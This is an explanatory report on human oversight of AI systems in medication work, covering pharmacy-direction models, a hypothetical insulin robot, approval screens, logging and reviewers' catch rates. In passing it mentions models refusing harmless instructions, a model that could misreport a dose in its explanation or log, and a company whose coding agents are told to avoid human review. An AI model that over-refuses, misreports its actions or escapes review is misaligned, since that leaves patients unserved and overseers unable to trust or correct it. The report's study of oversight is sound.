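MEDIC first uses fixed rules to standardise the doctor's wording. A small language model then picks out the verb, dose, route, frequency and any extra information. The model was trained on 1,000 directions that experts had labelled and on synthetic variations of them. Finally, fixed rules, rather than the model, assemble these parts into a sentence such as "take one tablet by mouth once daily". If a part conflicts with the drug database, or if the frequency is missing, MEDIC makes no suggestion and the technician writes the instructions.

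The researchers compared MEDIC with other models on 1,200 prescriptions, counting errors that could become near misses (errors a pharmacist catches before the medicine reaches the patient). The best set-up of Claude, a general-purpose model, made 4.38 times as many as MEDIC. One of Claude's errors added a bedtime dose of insulin. A model trained on 1.5 million pharmacy directions made 1.51 times as many as MEDIC. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ratios are weak evidence about current ones.

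MEDIC did better overall mainly because it made no suggestion for difficult prescriptions. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC did make a suggestion, the model with more training data made 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. But that model also wrote directions for the difficult remainder, with misleadingly high confidence scores. A robot's designer should therefore count an appropriate refusal as a success.

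When Amazon introduced MEDIC into live work, near misses involving directions fell by 33% compared with the previous software. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Near misses include only errors that pharmacists caught, so the number would also have fallen if pharmacists had become less careful because they trusted MEDIC. MEDIC's second function, flagging technicians' mistakes, detected 95.1% of past errors in an offline test, but Pais and colleagues report that its live performance differed.

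Amazon has continued to automate this work. *Pharmacy in the Cloud*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes services that extract text from faxed prescriptions, identify the drug and rewrite the directions. It says these services reduce errors but gives no error rates. Amazon says a pharmacist still reviews every prescription. Waikar (2025) reports in *An AI "Copilot" Can Reduce Prescription Errors That Put Patients at Risk* that Daniel Tawfik, a Stanford paediatrician, supports keeping a human in the loop because a pharmacist may catch important things that an AI system can't.

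*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) describes PharmGraph-Auditor, a system that checks the prescription itself rather than the directions. It uses a model to compare prescriptions step by step with a structured drug database. This might reveal a bad combination of drugs, but the database can't show whether a patient is about to eat.

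### The fasting patient and the nurse's screen

The doctor now types a new insulin order for 5 units with breakfast, plus 1 unit for every 50 mg/dl of glucose above 150. The patient's glucose is 300, so the model proposes 5 + 3 = 8 units. The arithmetic is correct, the dose is well under the limit, and the drug, route and time match the order.

But the night nurse wrote in the notes that the patient must not eat after midnight because she is having an endoscopy, and the model missed this. Five of the eight units are meant to cover a breakfast that she won't eat. If each unit lowers her glucose by about 50 mg/dl, the other three will bring it from 300 to 150. The five breakfast units could lower it by a further 250, which is more than the remaining 150.

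A fixed rule could block mealtime insulin for fasting patients, but only if staff recorded fasting in a field the software could read. The hospital should add that field, though it can't add one for every fact that might matter. For now, a nurse who knows the patient is fasting is the best person to stop the dose.

A screen that shows only "Insulin, 8 units, within limits" and an "approve" button would give the nurse no reason to object. A better screen would contain:

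- The exact action, such as "inject 8 units of rapid-acting insulin under the skin now", with the patient's name, date of birth and photograph.
- The doctor's original order beside the model's reading of it. For a handwritten order, this means an image of the handwriting.
- The calculation, split into 5 units for breakfast and 3 for high glucose. The word "breakfast" may be enough to alert the nurse.
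- The glucose reading and the last insulin dose, each with its time.
- Recent notes about food, surgery and procedures, copied directly from the record. If the model summarised them, it could omit the fasting note a second time.
- A question for the person at the bedside: "Is the patient about to eat?" Neither answer should be selected in advance. If the nurse answers "no", a fixed rule blocks the breakfast units even if the nurse also presses "approve".
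- Buttons to approve, change, reject or ask for help, all equally easy to press.

The question about eating lets a rule use what the nurse knows. If the nurse answers "no", the doctor can decide whether the patient still needs the 3 units for high glucose. A tired nurse may press "yes" out of habit, so the hospital has to test whether people notice the problem.

The screen should also show what the system doesn't know. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want systems to identify missing facts that could change a recommendation, and to ask for them when they are critical. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (Teymoorianfard, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) shows how often models may fail to look for such facts. In one of its simulations, three robots had to decide whether to deliver a medicine to a bedroom. A folder identified the medicine, and the medicine's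 pack pointed to a record showing whether someone had already given the dose. Five models averaged 49% correct, about what they would have scored by always refusing. In 88% of the failures, the team never obtained information it needed.

The researchers then made the robots share what they knew and label each condition as satisfied, failed or unknown before discussing the decision. Together with other changes to the discussion, this raised accuracy by up to 42 percentage points. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were nearly perfect at the household tasks without this help but still struggled with a hospital task that involved checking patients before an MRI scan. The insulin robot should likewise treat "fasting status unknown" as a reason to ask.

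Any on-screen explanation the model writes also needs checking, since the model could propose 8 units and describe them as 5. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose comparing generated medication instructions with structured data on the dose, timing and route. If the two contradict each other, a person must review the instructions before the patient sees them. The researchers have not yet tested the design with users.

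### The right dose at the wrong bed

A nurse might approve a lunchtime dose for a patient who can eat again after an endoscopy, but the robot could still inject it into someone else. *Cost-Optimized Systems Engineering for IoT-Enabled Robot Nurse in Infectious Pandemic Management* (2025) describes a prototype, RoboNurse, that follows stored routes from patient to patient on a set schedule. If two patients swapped beds, a robot that relied only on its route would treat the wrong one.

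A robot that recognises people from camera images can confuse two patients, especially if the light is poor or one is wearing an oxygen mask. Showing the nurse the robot's conclusion would not help much, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that their structured discussion could not correct the robots' perception errors. The insulin robot therefore needs a separate check, such as scanning the patient's wristband immediately before the injection and using a fixed rule to compare it with the approved patient's identity. If the patient moves away or the robot loses contact with the arm, it should scan again.

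Learned movement is also hard to test fully, because a blanket or a sudden twitch can create a situation that was not in the training data. Physical limits can reduce the harm from errors. If the syringe holds only the approved dose, a software fault cannot inject more than that. A limit on the arm's force should work even when the main program fails, as the protective circuits in the Therac-20 did.

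If a nurse has to be at the bedside anyway, automating the injection may save very little time. The robot could instead prepare the syringe and bring it to the nurse, who would give the injection. This would remove most of the risk from the robot's learned movements, so a developer who wants the robot to inject should have to show that the benefit justifies the added risk.

### Who may approve, and for how long

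The approver needs the relevant information and the authority to act on it. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues include insulin among the medicines that AI should not start, stop or substantially change by itself, and want a pharmacist and a prescriber to review such decisions. For the insulin robot, the doctor and pharmacist could approve the formula once, and the nurse could approve each injection under it. The nurse should be able to reject a dose but not raise it above the formula. Anyone, including the patient, should be able to stop the robot. If a nurse rejects a proposal, the system must not send the same one to a colleague to get a different answer.

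An approval should apply to one patient, one dose and a short period. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that can prescribe a controlled drug only after separate services have confirmed facts such as the absence of a dangerous interaction. Each confirmation carries a digital signature, the request's identifier and an expiry time. A nurse's approval could work the same way.

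Suppose the patient's glucose is 300 again before lunch, and the nurse approves 8 units at 12:45. The robot is then delayed by a broken lift and arrives at 1:20. The patient's glucose is now 200, for which the formula gives 5 + 1 = 6 units. If the approval expired after 15 minutes, the robot would have to request approval again. A new glucose result, a changed order, another dose of insulin or a software update should cancel an approval immediately.

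### When nobody answers

The robot also needs a safe state to default to if nobody responds, and it must never treat silence as approval. For the insulin injection, it should keep the syringe locked away and alert the nurse, then the nurse in charge, then a doctor. Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested a similar default in their simulations. If a minority of the robots still recommended holding after a final round of questions, the whole team held.

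Withholding a medicine can be dangerous too. A person with type 1 diabetes who misses too much insulin can develop a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. A patient whose blood pressure depends on a continuous infusion may die if the pump stops, so the pump's safe state is usually to continue at the last approved rate and sound an alarm. The designer has to choose a safe state for each action and specify how long it remains safe.

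Some models also refuse harmless instructions. The 72 models that Nakao and Takemoto tested refused 11.9% of them on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. A robot that refused a third of legitimate requests would cause many missed or late doses unless staff quickly took over.

### Stopping the robot mid-task

Staff need a physical stop button within reach from either side of the bed. It should act directly on the motors and the syringe, without waiting for the model or the network. Cutting the power might let the arm drop or leave the needle pressing into the patient, so engineers must define how the robot stops at each stage. Before the needle touches the skin, the arm can freeze and then back away. During the injection, the plunger should stop at once while the arm stays still or gives way gently, until a nurse tells it to withdraw.

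The robot must also measure how much insulin it has already given. Suppose the nurse approves 6 units and presses "stop" after 4. If the robot later restarted the whole task, the patient would receive 10 units in total. The robot should therefore propose the remaining 2 units separately and wait for a new approval. A single "continue" key would be a poor design. An operator in Tyler used one to restart the Therac-25 after an unexplained error, and the patient received a second overdose.

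Someone must also be able to stop the whole fleet. If staff on one ward find that the model misses fasting notes, robots on other wards probably have the same fault. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that pharmacists who oversee such systems need the authority to restrict or halt them. A pharmacist on duty could then suspend insulin proposals throughout the hospital while the robots continue to deliver other medicines.

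### What to log

For each dose, the log should contain the original order, the patient data that the model received, and the model's version and exact proposal. It should also show which rules the software applied, what appeared on the nurse's screen, and who approved, changed or rejected the dose and when. Ye and colleagues recommend FHIR AuditEvent and Provenance, existing health record standards that give different systems a common format for such entries. The original proposal must remain visible after a nurse changes it, or the hospital will lose evidence of the model's mistakes.

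The record of what happened at the bedside should come from the scanner, the syringe and the motors, because a model could write that it gave 6 units when the plunger stopped at 4. Staff can still read too much into sensor data. For example, a system may mistake taking a medicine out of its container for swallowing it (You and Zhou).

With a complete log, the hospital can find out why the model proposed breakfast insulin for a fasting patient. If the night nurse's note never reached the model, engineers need to repair the connection to the patient record. If the model received the note and proposed the insulin anyway, that repair would not help, and the hospital should suspend mealtime insulin proposals until it has a rule that blocks them whenever the patient's fasting status is unknown.

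## Checking that human reviewers catch errors

The insulin robot's log records that a nurse pressed "approve", but not whether the nurse read the dose. Approval protects patients only if reviewers have a good catch rate, which is the share of wrong proposals they notice and stop. The break-even calculation used an assumed catch rate of 70%. In experiments, reviewers have caught from 9% to 100% of planted errors, depending on the error and how they checked.

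The experiment that most resembles an approval point involved messages to patients. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Each error was missed by at least 65% of the doctors, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

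Doctors may take less care in a simulation than with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI's draft replies and edited nearly all of those they sent. But the drafts were longer than the clinicians' own replies, so some of the edits may only have shortened them.

### Why reviewers miss errors

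The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets the hardest part of the job and little practice at it. Clicking "approve" also takes less thought than keeping a log, and Bainbridge observed that even keeping a log does not guarantee operators' attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

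**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced readers, but still dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

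Automation bias also affects what medicines patients receive. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and anticoagulants. Training in AI does not reliably prevent such mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which flawed suggestions from a large language model made 44 AI-trained doctors less accurate, even though they could choose whether to consult it.

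Bainbridge, drawing on earlier research, wrote that even a motivated person cannot watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A pharmacist who approves orders one by one is more active than a control-room operator, but the work can become almost as monotonous if nearly every order is correct.

**Rare errors** are harder to notice, even at the start of a shift, because reviewers come to expect proposals to be correct. The MedStar researchers suspect this happened to their doctors, since most of the drafts contained no error. Hospital reviewers could miss a larger share of errors than those doctors did, because only 0.2% of proposals are faulty in the break-even example, compared with 22% of the MedStar drafts.

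If reviewers became less watchful as a model improved, they would undo part of the benefit of the better model. Suppose the model's error rate falls tenfold, from 2% to 0.2%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 40%. The share of proposals that are wrong and get past the reviewer then falls only fivefold, from 0.6% to 0.12%.

**Alert fatigue** means that people respond less to a warning after seeing it many times. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts and found that prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were sensible. Reviewers judged 63.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate for allergy alerts, but 27% to 87.5% for alerts about kidney function.

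At one large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions. A single combination of two anticoagulants caused almost half of the alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers were therefore usually right to override the alerts, but *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit, which leads clinicians to overlook important alerts.

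Alert fatigue and automation bias can look the same in practice, because in both cases the person clicks whichever button lets the work continue. With alert fatigue, the person overrides an alert and so rejects the software's advice, while with automation bias they accept its advice by approving a bad proposal.

**Time pressure** makes it harder to check each order carefully. At a hospital in Houston, pharmacists made 2.58 reported errors per 100 shifts when they verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 when they verified 201 to 400, and 11.11 when they verified more than 400, according to Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely*. Errors per shift would rise with the number of orders even if pharmacists were just as careful with each one. But from the lowest group to the middle one, errors more than tripled while orders roughly doubled, which suggests that pharmacists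 also became less accurate.

*Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* counts 92 errors in 1,887,751 orders, but the count comes from a voluntary reporting system, which can't include mistakes that nobody noticed. A hospital should not conclude from such a low figure that its pharmacists catch nearly every error.

**Loss of skill** takes longer to appear. A pharmacist who has stopped calculating children's doses may eventually lose the ability to recognise a wrong one. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats this as a long-term risk, because relying on AI gradually reduces chances to practise. Bainbridge noted that the most reliable automation may require the most spending on training, because operators get so little practice from their work.

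### What nurses' double checks achieve

Hospitals have had staff check each other's work for decades. Two nurses must often verify the patient, the drug and the dose before giving certain medicines. The second nurse is meant to check independently, so that the first nurse's expectations don't influence what the second one sees.

In practice, double checks are rarely independent. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises a study in which observers watched nurses give more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. Policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of the doses, but nurses carried one out in only 1% of those cases and shared information as they checked in 93%. The compulsory checks had no detectable effect on the number or severity of errors. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a medicine that did not require it, perhaps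 because they had a reason for doubt.

In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) put 82 nurses through simulations with planted errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7%. The second check added much less than it would have if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. If each nurse misses 33.7% of errors, both would then miss only 0.337 × 0.337 ≈ 11%, and the pair would catch 89%.

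Nurses with under five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker in a pair. One explanation is "social loafing", where people put in less effort when they share a task. Adding a second check did not significantly improve results for these nurses (73.0% alone and 67.0% in pairs), but experienced nurses improved from 63.2% to 82.5% with a second check. Independent checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

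Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. An American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring them for high-risk medicines and found no increase in errors or deaths among 4,417 children over 40 months. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* defends the practice and cites studies in which it detected up to 95% of errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to determine whether it works. ISMP partly agrees with Westbrook, because it also says hospitals should not double-check every high-alert medicine. The gain of 19 percentage points among experienced nurses seems large enough to justify an independent check for a few especially dangerous drugs, if the ward has time to do it properly.

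Catch rates also vary widely by type of error. The table combines results from the message simulation, two nursing simulations that ISMP cites, and *Opioid Room of Horrors*, in which hospital staff looked for hazards while giving an opioid.

| Error | Who checked | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose for the patient's weight | One nurse / two nurses | 9% / 33% |
| Wrong vial | One nurse / two nurses | 54% / 100% |
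| Wrong patient | Second nurse with a general checklist / with a specific prompt | 15% / 80% |
| Documented allergy | Hospital staff | 55% |
| Name on wristband differs from the record | Hospital staff | 60% |
| AI draft overlooks a child's diabetic emergency | Primary care doctors | 25% |

The studies differed too much to rank the errors precisely, but a wrong vial is probably easier to notice than a wrong dose. The nurse is holding the vial, while a wrong dose may look normal until someone repeats the calculation.

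ISMP also distinguishes between random slips, such as a miscalculation, and errors with an outside cause, such as a confusing label. A second person will rarely make the same slip, but a confusing label can mislead both people. Similarly, an outdated weight in the record can cause the model to recommend the wrong dose and the pharmacist to approve it.

### When people and AI do well together

Human review stops many errors. *Pharmacist intervention on prescribing errors* reports that hospital pharmacists intercepted 7,187 prescribing errors in six weeks, 175 of which could have been life-threatening. This is a strong reason to keep pharmacists involved, but nobody knows how many errors they missed, so these figures don't give a catch rate.

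Several trials have also found that doctors do better with AI than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In a trial described in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In an earlier trial, however, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only slightly higher (76%) than those without it (74%), although GPT-4 alone did much better than either group, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports.

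Design may explain some of the difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI helps more when doctors have been trained to use it or when the workflow makes them collaborate with it.

But higher accuracy mostly shows that the AI corrected the doctors, whereas an approval point depends on the person correcting the AI. In Chanda and colleagues' results, there were 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. The doctor kept the right answer in 31 (65%) and abandoned it in the other 17. A team can therefore become more accurate overall while its human member lets through about a third of the AI's errors that they were able to recognise.

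The most favourable result comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without AI. Following a wrong prediction made them less accurate in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.2%). The rate is low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. Those errors made the pathologists less accurate 10% of the time, which is still far better than the radiologists did with the mammograms. However, the pathologists were specialists who could judge the tissue for themselves, which a reviewer who sees only the model's summary cannot do.

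*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that, in real clinics, notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale, but it does not show whether they noticed its mistakes.

### Planting errors among real proposals

A hospital can test its reviewers most directly by planting known errors among real proposals and counting how many they stop. ISMP cites a 2001 pharmacy study in which researchers put artificial errors into medication carts and sample orders, and checkers detected 95% of them.

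The planted proposals must never reach a patient. A separate program should keep a list of them and block each one even if the reviewer approves it. It should then tell the reviewer at once that the proposal was a test, so that nobody acts on a false belief about the patient. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which proposals are tests. The planted errors should resemble those the model makes, including omissions, and a pharmacist should confirm that each one is wrong.

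Suppose a hospital pharmacy reviews 500 proposals a day, including five planted errors. After 20 days it will have 100 results. If reviewers caught 70 of the errors, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. But if only 20 of the errors overlooked an allergy and reviewers caught 14 of them, the catch rate for allergy errors is probably between 46% and 88%. The hospital therefore needs to test for months before it can compare types of error, and should start with the types most likely to kill someone.

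Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. If the model gets 0.2% of orders wrong, the pharmacy's reviewers normally face one wrong proposal a day, and five planted errors raise this to six. If this does make them more alert, the result applies only while the tests continue, so it would be a mistake to stop after a month and keep relying on a good score.

The time spent on each review can also give earlier warning. If it takes 20 seconds to read the order, the kidney results and the recent notes, a reviewer who approves after three seconds has not read them. A long review is weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have been interrupted by a phone call.

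A second check is the rejection rate. If 2% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of them, they should reject or change at least 1.4% of all proposals. If the rate drops to 0.2%, either the model has improved or reviewers have stopped checking carefully, and the hospital can use the planted errors to find out which. A high rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are doing their job well, as the drug alerts show, so the hospital should also have someone check a sample of rejected proposals to find out how many were correct.

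Before the test starts, the hospital should decide what result would stop the process. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 still contains a dangerous dose after the automatic checks, and that the hospital will accept at most one in 10,000. Reviewers must then catch at least 90% of the dangerous doses. By the 3/n rule, catching all of 30 planted errors would be good evidence that they do.

Most of the groups in the experiments would fail that test. If a hospital's reviewers fail it, the hospital should stop using the model to propose that kind of order and have staff write the orders until the problem is fixed. Engineers may be able to add a rule that blocks more of the errors before they reach a reviewer. Lowering the target to match the reviewers' performance would only hide the problem.

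### Comparing remedies

The benefit of showing reviewers the source beside the proposal depends on the source. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who were right at first resisted the model's wrong answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they thought none of its citations supported it. When they thought a citation did support it, they resisted in only 8 of 23 cases (35%). These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a passage about the right disease or drug can make a wrong answer look well supported.

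Showing reviewers of a medication order the patient's original data is probably safer than showing them a general reference. A reviewer who sees a photograph of the handwritten "5U" can notice that a proposal for 50 units is wrong, but a textbook page about insulin will seem relevant to either dose. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is another reason to put the relevant data on the same screen as the AI's proposal.

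The model's explanations have mixed effects. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, but a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. *AI Consilium* cites another experiment in which visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations.

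**Asking for the reviewer's own answer first** should reduce anchoring, because the reviewer can then compare the proposal with that answer. The results for experienced nurses support this, since each nurse in an independent check had to work without the other's conclusion. But the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first, and they still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. In the 2026 trial of first and second opinions, both sequences helped. The method is therefore worth trying for insulin or heparin, where the reviewer could enter a dose before seeing the model's, but it would take too long for every order. If the two doses differ, the software should require a reason before the reviewer can switch to the model's.

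**Warning reviewers about doubtful proposals** has the best direct evidence of helping them when AI advice is wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors, planted deliberately. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group without these warnings (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

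Half of the cases contained errors, so the benefit might be smaller when errors are rare. The trial also can't show whether the traffic light or the benchmark figure produced the benefit. If all three rating models made the same mistake as the main model, a green light could make the reviewer less careful, much as a misleading citation does.

**Asking specific questions** takes little effort and can greatly improve error detection. In the wrong-patient simulation, a prompt to verify the patient's identifiers raised detection from 15% to 80%. This supports asking the nurse, before mealtime insulin, "Is the patient about to eat?" rather than "Is this dose appropriate?" A long list of questions would bring back the fatigue, so each one should target an error that the model is known to make and that a fixed rule can't catch.

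**Cutting unnecessary requests** also makes sense, because half of the severe interaction alerts at the teaching hospital came from one combination of drugs. Improving the rule for that combination could remove thousands of interruptions. The hospital would then need to check whether prescribers paid more attention to the remaining alerts or kept dismissing them out of habit.

**Limiting reviews per shift** is sensible but has weaker support. In the Houston figures, heavier workloads were associated with more errors, but error rates were also higher on evening shifts and weekdays, so the number of orders may not be the only cause. In the 2001 test with artificial errors, neither workload nor time on shift affected detection. A universal limit such as 200 orders has no good basis. A hospital can instead compare how many planted errors its reviewers catch early and late in a shift, and hand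 the queue to someone else before the catch rate drops below its chosen minimum.

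## Calculating how much review a growing volume of outputs needs

A tired reviewer can hand the queue to a colleague only if the hospital employs enough reviewers. A model can start producing ten times as many proposals within days, but a hospital would need years to hire and train ten times as many pharmacists.

### How errors and review time grow

Suppose a system makes N proposals a day, and a share p of them are still wrong after the automatic checks. If reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones and spend t seconds on each proposal, then each day

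wrong actions that reach patients = N × p × (1 − c)

review time = N × t

The number of errors that reach patients and the time needed for review both double when the number of proposals doubles. Under the assumptions of the break-even calculation, 0.2% of proposals are wrong, reviewers catch 70% of those, and each review takes 30 seconds. With 5,000 proposals a day, ten are wrong, reviewers stop seven of them, and three reach patients. The reviews take 42 hours, so the hospital needs six reviewers if each spends seven hours a day on them. With 50,000 proposals a day, 100 are wrong, 30 reach patients, and the hospital needs about 60 reviewers.

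If it still has only six, they can spend just 3 seconds on each proposal. That is too short for a proper check, so the catch rate would fall well below 70%. If it fell to 10%, 90 wrong actions would reach patients every day.

To keep missed errors at three a day, p × (1 − c) must fall tenfold, from 0.06% to 0.006%. A better model could achieve this by getting only 0.02% of proposals wrong. Otherwise reviewers would have to catch 97% of the errors, which few groups in the experiments managed.

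Whether three a day is the right target depends on why the volume grew. If the system now serves ten times as many patients, 30 wrong actions a day leave each patient with the same risk as before. If it makes ten times as many decisions about the same patients, 30 wrong actions a day raise each patient's risk tenfold, unless the extra decisions are less dangerous.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that where errors do severe harm, tolerance depends on the absolute number of serious failures, even if AI makes fewer errors than people. The public may well react that way, but a hospital should also count the errors the system prevents. If staff used to make 45 errors a day on 50,000 decisions and the system makes 30 on the same number, there are 15 fewer errors a day.

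### How long a review takes

The 30 seconds is an assumption. Hospitals rarely measure how long staff spend checking AI output, and most available figures are for clinical notes, not medication orders.

In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of 68 orthopaedic patients, editing an AI-written note took 55 seconds on average, while writing one from scratch took 81. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates from typical reading speeds that just reading 248 AI notes would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations.

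If checking a medication order took 45 seconds, the hospital would need nine reviewers for 5,000 proposals and about 90 for 50,000. If it took 4.5 minutes, the hospital would need 54 reviewers for 5,000 proposals and more than 500 for 50,000. A short order should take less time to read than a whole note, but a careful reviewer also has to look at the patient's record.

Clinicians can end up spending the time that AI saves them in writing on reading instead. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that hospital clinicians wrote replies faster when they used the AI's draft, but spent longer reading before they acted, so their total time in the inbox was similar. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, 164 emergency clinicians wrote some notes with AI and some without, and spent about as long editing each kind. Clinicians may not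 notice when they are saving little time. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, many felt that AI drafts reduced their burden, although measured time savings were inconsistent. A hospital should therefore time its reviewers instead of asking them how much time they save.

The Houston pharmacists' workload also suggests that six reviewers is too few. The orders in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* come to about 5,200 a day, close to the 5,000 proposals in the smaller example. Fifty pharmacists shared that work, though they presumably had other duties and days off. Six people reviewing 5,000 proposals would each handle more than 800 per shift. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* reports that the risk of errors in Houston was highest above 400 orders per shift. With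 a limit of 400 per shift, 5,000 proposals would need 13 reviewers and 50,000 would need 125.

### What happened when AI wrote more code than people could review

The most detailed data on AI output outgrowing reviewers' capacity come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are added to the product.

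By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. Some of these silent approvals may have followed a careful reading. But if reviewers had read all the additional pull requests just as carefully, they would probably have commented on more of them.

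The measures of quality showed no sudden drop. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people no longer looked for. However, He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't capture how hard the code will be to maintain. A software company can also undo a faulty change after release, which a hospital can't do with an injected dose.

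Developers disagree about whether to keep human review at all. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey, warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews, but also reports that developers find AI review helpful for quality and speed. One company, StrongDM, has a deliberate policy against human review and instructs its coding agents that humans must not review the code. In the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, human review shrank as the volume grew. They recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go without human review, and hospitals should do the same for medication orders.

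In research that Naito cites, patent examiners who were promoted had fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. A rushed pharmacist might similarly approve more orders, because finding a reason to reject one takes time.

### Queues and late doses

Reviewers can also fall behind even when there are enough of them for the average workload, because proposals arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. If reviewers have little spare time, they can't clear the backlog from one busy spell before the next one starts.

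Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to human review of AI drafts. For one reviewer and randomly timed arrivals,

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Here ρ is the load, the share of the reviewer's working time that reviews take up, and v measures how much review times vary. When the load rises from 80% to 99%, the first factor rises from 4 to 99. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

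Several reviewers who share one queue do better, because whoever is free takes the next proposal. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses a related formula for this case. The table applies both formulas to 30-second reviews, with v set to 1.

| Load | Average wait with one reviewer | Average wait with six reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
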